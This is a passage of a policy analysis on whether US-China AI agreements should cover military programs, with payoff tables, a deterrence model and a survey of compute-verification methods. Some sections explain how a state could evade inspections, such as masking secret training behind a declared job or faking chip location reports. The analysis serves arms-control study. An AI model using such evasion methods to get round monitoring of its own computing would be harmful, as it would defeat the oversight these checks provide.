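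The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for harm their models unintentionally cause to third parties. Military contractors have often escaped that kind of liability. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled on a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the water pressure. It held that a manufacturer is generally not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer had warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government did not. Congress could set a different rule for AI, but the drafters would have to address the issue.

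Finally, an agency might train the model itself, perhaps in the secure computing facilities that Trump's memorandum ordered. The agency would probably be exempt even if a bill never mentioned national security, because courts normally presume that a law regulating a "person" does not cover the federal government. The Supreme Court applied that presumption in 2019, when it held that the Postal Service was not a "person" entitled to use a procedure Congress had created for challenging patents. A Commerce Department regulator would also struggle to stop a training run at the Pentagon, because both departments answer to the president and the Pentagon is by far the more powerful.

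American nuclear regulation already works this way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial power reactors, but not the navy's reactors or the factories that make warheads. In 1988, after serious safety problems at the weapons plants, Congress created a separate board that can inspect the plants and publish recommendations, which the energy secretary may reject. Congress could create a similar board for government AI laboratories, and the intelligence agencies might accept nothing stronger.

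The table compares what each instrument or proposal would do. For proposals, the answers describe what would happen if a government adopted them.

| Instrument | Binding? | Covers militaries? | Checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China talks in Geneva, May 2024 | No commitments | No defence body listed on either side | No |
| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Political promise only | Yes, both countries, but only for the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
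| Super Intelligence Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No limits agreed | Unstated; economic officials lead it | No |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | No published text | Yes, both countries, by Bessent's account | No |
| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Undecided | Yes, for weapons | Undecided |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | No clear commitment on military programs | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
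| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July 2026 | No; a request to the US government | Possibly, if governments let others use the tools on them | Would help develop the means |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Yes | Aimed at frontier labs; reaches the US military mainly through its suppliers | Yes, by outside testers and evaluators inside labs |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, but without binding safety standards | Mainly through suppliers | Yes, by evaluations |
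| MONITOR Act | Yes | Mainly through suppliers, and only for models they release | Yes, before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, with most measures starting after 18 months | Mainly through suppliers, perhaps including their classified work | Yes, by government evaluators inside companies |

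## Does exempting one's own military weaken the case for binding China's?

The American proposals of 2026 would mainly limit companies, so Beijing can fairly ask why the PLA should accept limits that the Pentagon would not. But a military exemption in domestic law does little by itself to weaken the case for binding China's armed forces. Refusing to put one's own armed forces under the same agreement would weaken it much more, because China would have no reason to sign and good reason to expect the restricted work to continue in secret.

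### Chinese criticism of American military AI

On 11 March 2026, eleven days into the war with Iran, a reporter asked China's defence ministry about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of companies' AI. Jiang Bin, the ministry's spokesman, answered that giving algorithms power over life and death would erode ethical restraints on war. He said it could also let the technology run out of control, and might even bring about the disaster in the film *The Terminator*. He added that China opposed using a lead in AI to seek "absolute military dominance".

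In the English version of the ministry's bilingual transcript, Jiang also says that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, and China Daily (2026) reported that version. The Chinese version has only the more general statement that humans should direct military uses of AI. The difference is probably due to careless editing, since the ministry did make the point about weapons in September. Still, anyone who wants to hold Beijing to a statement should check that it also appears in the Chinese text.

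Foreign newspapers soon reported the criticism. Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI* (2026) covered it in Pakistan the next day, alongside the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Jiang did not describe the rules the PLA follows or offer to limit its use of AI.

In June, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai analysed Trump's memorandum on national-security AI in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). They pointed out that the memorandum leaves open whether Congress, the courts or the president decides where the red lines are, and called its limits "more of a policy posture than a credible political commitment". They also expected other major countries to watch the American military's adoption of AI and adjust their own policies.

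Much of this is fair, and American critics had said similar things. The Fudan researchers took most of their evidence from American sources, including the memorandum, newspapers and comments by Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official. Nobody outside China could write an equally detailed criticism of the Central Military Commission's rules for AI.

Some Chinese scholars also use American practice as a reason to arm. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, argue that American military AI makes a pre-emptive nuclear strike and an arms race more likely. They recommend that China promote global rules for military AI but also greatly strengthen its own "intelligentised" combat forces. The reciprocity argument predicts this spiral, but it is less clear that American exemptions are driving it. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, cites Xi's goal of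 basically modernising the PLA by 2035, with AI as an important part of the plan. Xi announced that goal in 2017, before most of the American rules existed.

Qi, who teaches at Peking University, is also kinder to Washington than the defence ministry was. Qi describes the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as a form of institutionalised restraint and finds the two governments' stated principles broadly compatible. The Chinese documents Qi compares with the directive are position papers and diplomatic initiatives, which contain no instructions for PLA officers.

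The Tsinghua scholars who have written most about cooperation propose that both sides keep exemptions within agreed limits, rather than asking Washington to give up its own. This suggests that the American exemptions may not be Beijing's main objection. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) complains that the United States has broadened its definition of national security to justify export controls and investment screening. Xiao proposes that both governments mark out sensitive areas where they cannot cooperate, and then stop enlarging them. In a chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao advises building on existing agreements of principle about military AI "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues". If Washington offered to open its military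 programs, China would have to open its own in return, and it may not want to.

### How much a civil-only agreement would achieve

Chinese criticism is a smaller problem for a civil-only agreement than the risk that work could move outside its scope. The figures in the following example are illustrative, because nobody outside the two governments knows the real ones.

Suppose the world has 100 units of frontier computing, meaning the computing power used to build and run the most capable models. Military and intelligence programs already use 10. An agreement cuts civilian use from 90 units to 45, and some of the displaced work moves into exempt programs.

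| Displaced work that moves | Civilian computing | Exempt computing | Total | Fall in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 10 | 55 | 45% |
| Half | 45 | 32.5 | 77.5 | 22.5% |
| Nine tenths | 45 | 50.5 | 95.5 | 4.5% |

If *s* is the share of computing that was initially exempt and *d* is the fraction of displaced work that moves, total computing falls by 0.5(1 − *s*)(1 − *d*).

The column for exempt computing is more worrying than the total. If half the displaced work moves to exempt programs, the total still falls by more than a fifth, but military and intelligence computing more than triples. Those programs frighten the other side most, and outside safety evaluators are least likely to see them.

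It is hard to guess how much work would move. Secure facilities take years to build, and many AI researchers would not want, or could not get, a security clearance. But some exemptions, including the EU's, cover contractors, so a defence ministry could make work exempt just by hiring the data centre where it is already done. The agreement would need a rule against this, and someone able to tell a real defence contract from a nominal one.

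An agreement that limits only civilian AI might also affect the United States and China differently. The American military gets most of its frontier AI from companies, so limits on those companies would slow it down too. *Drawing the Line* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, summarises a study by Georgetown's CSET which found that state-owned defence groups and research institutes remain important suppliers of military AI in China. If those suppliers count as military and are therefore exempt, the agreement could hurt the United States more. This is speculative, because the study also found that private Chinese vendors play a growing role. But it gives American hawks a reason to dislike military exemptions that is unrelated to fairness.

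### Domestic exemptions and treaty promises

The reciprocity argument wrongly treats a gap in a domestic law as a position on treaties. Military exemptions are too common to reveal much about what a government would sign. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions comparable to the EU's recur across its sample. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* notes that the most robust civilian frameworks leave out military uses. Yet nearly every country, including China, the United States and all EU members, has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds armies and lets inspectors onto military sites.

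The EU's exclusion is especially weak evidence, because the EU does not command any of the armies it left out. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes in *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe* (2024) that the law intentionally avoids regulating member states' militaries directly. The AI Act would not stop France from binding its own army by signing a treaty. Most European governments gave up anti-personnel mines by treaty, although Poland, Finland and the Baltic states have recently left that treaty because they fear Russia.

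The division of powers does not fully explain the exclusion, which also covers private contractors. France, the exclusion's strongest defender, may dislike any outside scrutiny of its security services, whether from Brussels or an international inspectorate. A French diplomat could remove that doubt fairly easily by stating which French programs a treaty would cover.

Unlike the EU, the US federal government has authority over both its companies and its armed forces, so it exempted national security systems by choice. It can also bind them, and it has imposed limits in areas at least as sensitive as AI. In 2015, for example, Congress restricted military and CIA interrogators to the methods in an army manual. A similar statute on AI would reassure Beijing more than another presidential memorandum.

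Domestic exemptions start to matter once a government has to carry out an agreement it has signed, because at present nobody outside the American national security agencies could enter an NSA data centre to check compliance. China could fairly demand that any US implementing law contain no clause like the one in the 1998 law that allows chemical weapons inspections to be refused. Washington should demand the same of China's Central Military Commission, though it may never be allowed to read the commission's rules.

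Other states have their own reasons for refusing limits. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, quotes a Russian diplomat at a UN debate in May 2023. He or she acknowledged that many delegations gave priority to human control, then said that "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different." A better American law seems unlikely to have changed those priorities.

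### Would only the United States keep its promises?

Many American opponents of an agreement make nearly the opposite of the reciprocity argument. They think equal promises would be unfair to the United States because it would keep them and China would not.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) give the bluntest version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish think tank. They argue that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American law will make the United States comply. They also think China would benefit from anything that slowed everyone down, because it is behind in models and chips. As precedents, they cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. They consider verification almost impossible because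 the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see.

In a separate paper, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) adds that Washington tends to protect the negotiating process, and so keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles partly supports this. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019. Because it did eventually withdraw, a violator cannot count on the United States to keep observing an agreement indefinitely.

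R Street, a free-market think tank, argues in *AI Dialogue with China* that the US and Chinese governments should set up crisis channels and discuss military AI, but that Washington must avoid enforceable limits "at all costs". The article's main example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the tonnage of battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934, after the other members had spent years planning their navies around the treaty's limits. The article also cites the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program as a warning.

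American military and intelligence work faces more outside scrutiny than China's. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb, a project that some American officials had thought might violate the Biological Weapons Convention. No Chinese newspaper could publish such a story about the PLA. American contractors can sue the Pentagon, as Anthropic did. *Drawing the Line* reports that in May 2026 senators publicly questioned a Pentagon official about a request to raise one autonomous-weapons budget from $225 million to $55 billion.

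But these checks work best when there is a rule to break. A civil-only agreement would leave both countries' military programs lawful, so an American court would have nothing to enforce against the Pentagon, and a whistleblower would have no breach to report. American courts would still hold American companies to the deal. A civil-only agreement should therefore be a serious worry for anyone who expects China to cheat and America to comply, because China could pursue military AI without breaking it.

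American openness also works slowly. The germ bomb project had begun in 1997, four years before the newspaper story. That is a long time in AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it catches up in 12 months. An exposé that took four years would appear three years after the follower had caught up.

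Secrecy about AI has further narrowed the difference in openness between the United States and China. *Drawing the Line*, by Zhang Aoran, describes a "visibility gap" in the classified networks where American forces now use commercial models. Confidentiality clauses may stop companies from explaining how their models are used, and even some members of Congress struggle to get the technical details. Courts mostly hear disputes about contracts and procedure, not operations. Zhang works at a Chinese university and has an obvious interest in making this argument, but it matches what happened after the Minab school strike and after the repeal of the 2024 safeguards. In this field the United States polices itself, largely in private. But it remains much more open than China, because it still has elected committees with a right to ask questions, inspectors general, and journalists who in most cases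 won't go to prison for publishing the answers.

China's military activity is partly visible to outsiders. The CSET study that Zhang cites analysed 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the PLA from 2023 and 2024. In 2021, researchers in California used commercial satellite photographs to find more than a hundred new missile silos in a Chinese desert. Such sources can show what the PLA is buying and where it is building, but not what it is training in a military data centre.

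The critics' conclusion also doesn't quite follow from their examples. The Soviet Union could hide its biological weapons because the treaty had no inspectors, which is a reason not to sign an AI treaty without them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls the naval limits, which the critics also cite, the most successful attempt at arms control between the world wars. They worked for a while because spies could count battleships. R Street replies, in effect, that AI has no equivalent of tonnage. This objection is serious, and whether it holds depends on whether inspectors can measure something useful, such as computing power.

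Deterrence does not require certain detection either. With Gan's assumed values, a 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to make it not worth attempting. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Monitoring at that level would deter a government that weighs the odds, but not one that has already decided to cheat, which is what Dodge and Hochberg believe about Beijing. Gan also assumes that the other side restarts its own program once it finds out. If Washington ignores violations, as the National Institute paper claims, monitoring would not deter cheating, however likely it was to detect it.

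Dodge and Hochberg would rather strictly limit China's access to chips, cloud services, software and talent. They admit that the existing controls are often evaded. In one case, Singapore charged three men with misrepresenting where servers were going. Such controls have an advantage over a treaty because a seller can impose them without China's consent. But Dodge and Hochberg dismiss limits on computing as impossible to inspect, and then rely on the United States to track the same chips without any inspectors in China.

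### The case for talking anyway

The best-known reply to the sceptics answers a narrower question than the one they raise. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), written just before the May summit, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler argue that talks can prevent accidents without restricting American technology. The two militaries could discuss, for example, what should happen when one side's drone ship collides with the other's, or when an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target. They accept that Beijing has a poor record, citing a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity, but think Washington can still negotiate with confidence because it already has a public policy on military AI that its diplomats can explain with authority.

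That last argument has weakened since May. After Trump's June memorandum, an American diplomat can describe the old weapons directive but can't promise that it will last. China can't credibly complain, because it has not published a comparable directive, but the American advantage that Stokes and Remler described has shrunk.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) goes somewhat further and recommends that Washington begin discussions with China "in earnest". It concedes that this may not be the time for arms control, because governments are still working out what they want from military AI, so it recommends confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits.

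So the supporters of talks and R Street disagree less than their titles suggest. They all want the two governments to discuss military AI, and none of them wants Washington to sign a cap on military capability soon. They are probably right that talks are worth having, since a warning about a runaway system takes little effort and could prevent a war. But this does not show that the United States could safely accept a limit, or that talks would lead to one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how governments that see AI as an arms race all say they support "responsible AI" while putting off concrete constraints. Talks about military AI could easily continue for years in the same way, without producing concrete limits.

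### Why both governments might prefer to stay exempt

A simple game, again with invented numbers, shows when offering reciprocity would help. Two governments already have a civil-only agreement, and each decides whether to open its military programs to inspection and limits as well. A government gains 3 points if the other opens its programs, because it then has less to fear. It loses points if it opens its own, because inspectors may learn things that would help an enemy. If both stay exempt, each scores 0.

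| What the governments do | If exposure costs 1 point | If exposure costs 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Both open | 2 each | −1 each |
| Only one opens | −1 for the one that opens, 3 for the other | −4 for the one that opens, 3 for the other |
| Both stay exempt | 0 each | 0 each |

When exposure lowers a government's payoff by 1 point, both governments would be better off opening together than staying exempt. But neither will open alone, and each is tempted to stay shut while the other opens. The reciprocity argument is right here, because if Washington demanded access to PLA laboratories and exempted its own, it would be asking Beijing to accept −1 when it can have 0. The remedy is an agreement under which access starts on both sides at the same time and stops if either refuses.

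If exposure lowers each side's score by 4 points, an American offer to open its own programs achieves nothing, because both China and the United States would rather have no inspectors than mutual inspectors. Mutual exemption is then reciprocal, and it leaves both militaries free to do as they like. The scores also leave out other countries, which might suffer badly if a military model escaped control but have no say in the choice.

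Arms control commonly fails because monitoring would expose too much about the state being monitored. Coe and Vaynman argue that a monitoring system has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing enough to endanger the state that accepts it, and that often no system can do both. They found this problem in nearly every Cold War negotiation between the superpowers, and most of the agreements that succeeded covered weapons each side could monitor from outside. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though, by Coe and Vaynman's account, it had nothing to hide. Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow it.

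AI looks like a hard case by this standard. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and economies use them. They found that agreements almost never emerged in a "dead zone" where the uses look alike and the technology is widely used, as with drones and cyber weapons. Most military AI seems to belong there. An inspector checking one model on a military network might also see targeting data, intelligence sources and weaknesses in unrelated systems.

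Nuclear technology escaped the dead zone although its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the limited number of facilities that use it, which meant inspectors could look closely without seeing much else. A very large training run is somewhat similar because it needs an enormous data centre, which a government could keep separate from its operational networks. The harm from exposure might therefore be nearer 1 for a limit on training and nearer 4 for a limit on how armies use AI in battle. Inspection methods that protect secrets could lower both.

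Gan's model gives a rough idea of how little exposure might ruin a deal. Each country scores 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances while the other stays paused, the first scores 3.2 and the second 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Enough monitoring to deter cheating lowers each country's score by about 0.86 at the start of the pause, which still leaves it 0.64 better off than in a race.

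Gan counts the resources used for monitoring but leaves out the secrets it would expose. If opening military sites caused either government a loss of more than 0.64 from exposed secrets, that government would rather race. A smaller loss would still shorten the agreement. Chips keep improving and multiplying during a pause, so a secret program could catch up faster as time passes, and deterring one would take increasing amounts of monitoring. In Gan's example, the pause stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Adding a loss of 0.3 for exposed secrets would bring that forward to about month 12. Gan stresses that the underlying values are illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts.

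Preferences like these can change. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to sign an agreement. Some hedge by choosing light monitoring, while others, who had expected deception, take a calculated risk on intensive inspection. An agreement covering only civilian AI could also change these preferences. If it pushed enough work into military laboratories to triple their size, each government would have much more to gain from inspecting the other's laboratories, but also much more to hide in its own.

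## Ways an agreement could cover military programs and how each would be checked

An agreement between the United States and China could handle military AI in four main ways. The two governments could leave their armed forces and intelligence agencies out and say so openly. They could ban particular military acts, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. They could limit large training runs regardless of who owns the computers. Or they could adopt that general limit but allow a few military exceptions, each declared to the other side and kept under an agreed cap.

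| Design | What it binds | What it leaves free | How the other side would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-only agreement with a declared mutual exemption | Companies and civilian agencies | All military and intelligence work | Inspections and whistleblowers on the civilian side; military work could not be a breach |
| Conduct limit | Named military acts | Research, training and every other use | Mostly from the effects, after the act |
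| Computing limit for all owners | Every large training run, including an army's | Small models, and the use of existing ones | Intelligence on large sites, chip counts and inspections |
| General limit with capped exceptions | The same, except at declared military sites | Work at those sites, up to the cap | The same, plus any undeclared site or work above the cap |

The main attraction of a civil-only agreement is that it needs no inspectors at secret sites. Declaring the exemption also helps a little, since neither government could accuse the other of bad faith for using it. But work could still move into the exempt programs, so the agreement would at least need a list of exempt sites and contractors.

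The 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons is an existing example of a conduct limit. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a report from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, Camp and Bachman (2025) called it the most significant advance in US-China talks on AI. They suggested building on it with an official dialogue about military uses. Vaynman and Volpe give a general reason to prefer conduct limits for technologies like AI, which is that outsiders can often see what a state does with a capability even when they can't see the capability itself. The 1925 Geneva Protocol took this approach, banning only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

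The drawback, as they admit, is that other states can respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a rule against attacking hospitals with drones, but it makes the approach useless for a rule about nuclear launches, because nobody would be able to respond afterwards.

### How inspection exposes other secrets

A computing limit that covers armies works only if each government can learn something about the other's secret sites. Coe and Vaynman explain why governments so rarely allow this, using a formal model in which one state may arm in secret while another watches it. For example, China could be the state that might cheat and the United States the one that watches, though the results are similar when both can cheat.

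Without a deal, China arms, and the United States either tolerates it or responds with a build-up or an attack. All of this is expensive, so a deal that prevents it leaves something to share. The United States can offer China part of the savings and withdraw the offer if it catches China cheating. Leaving out a small discount for delay, China can be relied on to comply only if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

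Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the United States detects a program that has not yet succeeded. The bracket on the left is the chance that either success or detection reveals the cheating. S is the total saving from the deal, G is how much better off China would be if it succeeded than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying.

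With invented values of 4 for S, 10 for G and 0.4 for k, a program with a 20 percent chance of success requires a 25 percent chance of detection. If better algorithms raise the chance of success to 30 percent, the required chance of detection doubles to 50 percent.

The deal must also be safe for China. Inspectors looking for a forbidden program will see other things too, and they may eventually learn so much that the United States would gain more by using the information in an attack or an arms race than by keeping the deal. Suppose that at one site this happens once monitoring is good enough to give a 40 percent chance of detection. A deal is then possible if it requires a 25 percent chance, but not if it requires 50 percent. Faster AI progress could raise the requirement and ruin an agreement even if neither government became more hostile or secretive.

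The model predicts that if inspections revealed only whether China was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because China could let inspectors in everywhere. The obstacle is that inspectors would also see whatever else is at the sites they visit.

### A classified data centre

An American intelligence agency might train models in the same data centre where it translates intercepted calls and prepares cyberattacks. Chinese inspectors checking whether a training run stayed below an agreed limit would ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what job they are running. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the answers would also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities support national-security work. Even a record of electricity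 use alone might reveal a surge of activity before an operation.

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, adds that the inspected government also has to worry that a rival could keep the data and study it later with better AI. Better analysis makes cheating easier to catch, but it also makes each harmless-looking figure more revealing, so a government may hand over less.

Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worse where the government runs the site and controls the press, because inspectors have more to discover there. Inspections under equal rules would therefore probably reveal more about China than about the United States, at least at sites that companies run. The difference might be small at an NSA data centre.

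Even if governments did their large military training runs in separate buildings, inspectors would learn how much computing power the military had. Daley wants monitoring systems that let the inspected side check what data the systems have collected, kept and passed on. He accepts that some information will inevitably leak and that nobody has shown such a system can work against a determined state.

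Technical progress won't settle how much doubt a government should accept. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments, not results from seismology. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise always describe one more way to cheat and demand that inspectors be able to rule it out.

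### What inspectors can check today

Arms inspectors have sometimes been able to check compliance with a measurement that reveals little else. The 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts that inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can distinguish a dangerous AI model from a harmless one, so most proposals would instead measure the chips and electricity used to build a model.

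| Method | State of development | Main weakness at a military site |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and other intelligence | In use | Can find a large site but not show what runs there |
| Counting chips and visiting sites | Possible now | Needs access, and gives only occasional checks |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible now, with uncertain results | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
| Power meters | Meters exist; proof of what the chips did does not | The operator can disguise one job as another |
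| Chips that report their own location | Proposed | Someone who extracts the chip's secret key can fake the location |
| Devices that record what chips compute | Some basic security features in use; versions fit for a treaty unbuilt or untested | Reveal nothing about sites without them |
| Proofs that hide the model | Demonstrated on small models | Far too slow and costly for frontier models |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six fairly independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think governments could eventually make all six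 work. For now, they expect that a determined state could get around the technical ones, and nobody knows how well the other three would work.

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure declared chips stayed there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but it cites an earlier judgment that the most demanding checks are not yet feasible. These include short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. A rival would probably want those checks at a military site.

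Keeping inspectors outside the building would protect more secrets than letting them in. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for up to thirteen years, weighing and sometimes x-raying vehicles as they left. At a data centre, monitors at the perimeter could measure electricity, heat and network traffic.

Power measurements are easier to take than to interpret. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers an operator who controls the jobs, the clock speeds and the number formats, and an inspector who sees only total power use. Even if nobody can tamper with the meter, the inspector has to assume that the declared job ran. An army could declare a huge translation job, run only part of it and use the remaining electricity for secret training.

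To rule this out, inspectors could rerun samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. They would then need the code and data, which are among the things an intelligence agency most wants to hide. In principle, the operator could avoid this problem with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model or the input. Researchers have done this for small models, but *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that the extra time and computing for frontier models would be orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable. A government might pay more than a company would to keep a secret, but probably not orders of magnitude more.

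Special hardware could instead keep a tamper-resistant record of what the chips did. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests installing such devices in government and even military data centres, and argues that this could matter more for international verification than installing them at companies. Both sides would have to trust the devices, which is difficult when each suspects the other of tampering with chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to avoid that problem by monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world. An intelligence agency might object even more to that, since its secrets pass through the connection.

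None of these devices helps with an undeclared site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible verification methods, including a group for finding covert projects, but it ranks them by informal judgment rather than test results. Baker and colleagues warn that a verification system is only as strong as its weakest part. For military AI, that part is probably the search for hidden sites.

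### A draft treaty that binds the state itself

The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. They accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

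The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit slightly below what developers used for near-frontier models in 2025. Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility.

Unlike the EU's AI Act, the draft contains no military exclusion. Under Article IV, each government promises "to not conduct" training runs above the limit and to stop others from doing so, which covers its own military and intelligence agencies. Article II also presumes that anyone who develops AI above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a defence ministry could not exempt its model by showing that it was only for logistics.

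The approval procedure would be hard for an intelligence agency to accept. For a medium-sized run, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve it in writing, and the treaty's technical staff would need access to all the code and training data. They could not take storage devices away, but an agency that trained on intercepted messages would still have to show those messages to foreigners. Most agencies would probably give up such runs or keep them below 10²² operations.

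To protect secrecy, Article VII would allow sensitive facilities to have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. In their notes, Scher and colleagues give military and intelligence data centres as the reason. They insist that someone must still verify that no forbidden work is done at these sites, and they worry that other countries might find the special treatment unfair.

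The clause on surprise inspections would require a government to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But every inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own base. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. Negotiators who use this draft should change the consensus rule before anything else.

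Another clause of Article IV could accommodate military exceptions. The clause lets the treaty's technical body approve larger training runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but any council member can veto an approval. The United States and China could therefore each block an exception for the other's military. Governments would probably prefer to negotiate fixed exceptions in advance.

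An exception meant for modest military work would have to cap the size of each training run as well as the number of exempt chips. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s running for a year could do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to train a single model with 300 times the compute the draft allows.

A right to withdraw might serve some of the same purpose as an exception, because a government that could leave quickly would have less need for an exempt program as insurance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for an agreement that limits computing, because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build. The notice would be of little use, however, if a country could secretly build the data centre before announcing its withdrawal.

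### Weapons software and large training runs

The most common objection to military AI limits is that nobody can inspect software inside a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe expect that the signs of military use would be buried in source code, and that states would refuse to show code that might reveal weaknesses in other systems. Even if an inspector read a drone's software, the army could change it soon afterward. Limits on computing power would also miss much military AI, because small models are often good enough for narrow military tasks, as Baker and colleagues note.

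The usual reply is that large training runs are much easier to detect than the use of an existing model in a weapon. They need thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and usually months of work. Coe and Vaynman make a similar distinction for nuclear weapons. Making fissile material takes large plants and a long time, while assembling it into a weapon is a smaller job that many military bases could do. Training a frontier model is more like making fissile material, and putting an existing model into a drone is more like assembling the weapon.

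How good the reply is depends on how high the limit is. Scher and colleagues estimate how hard it would be to find data centres of different sizes, and calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The table extends that calculation to larger sites, assuming they run equally efficiently, and adds a limit 100 times higher.

| H100-equivalent chips | How hard the site is to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
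|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Challenging | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Quite difficult below about this size | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A military would need a conspicuous data centre to break the higher limit in a few months. It could break the lower limit in 12 days with only 1,000 chips, which it might hide on an existing base. The lower limit is safer if everyone obeys it, but harder to check. It also has to be lowered over time, because the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds a year, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use.

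Finding a large site doesn't reveal what happens there. An American official argued similarly in 1967 that governments could often locate nuclear plants on their own but needed inspectors to find out what the plants were doing. Once training is over, a model can be copied into any number of weapons. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an old one dangerously. A computing limit would therefore slow the arrival of more capable military models but leave armies largely free to use the ones they have.

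Daley suggests a milder version, in which governments would declare and monitor large runs without capping them. This would give each side warning of what the other was building. It would still need much the same access as a cap, and a country that expected a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to give warning.

### What each government would have to change

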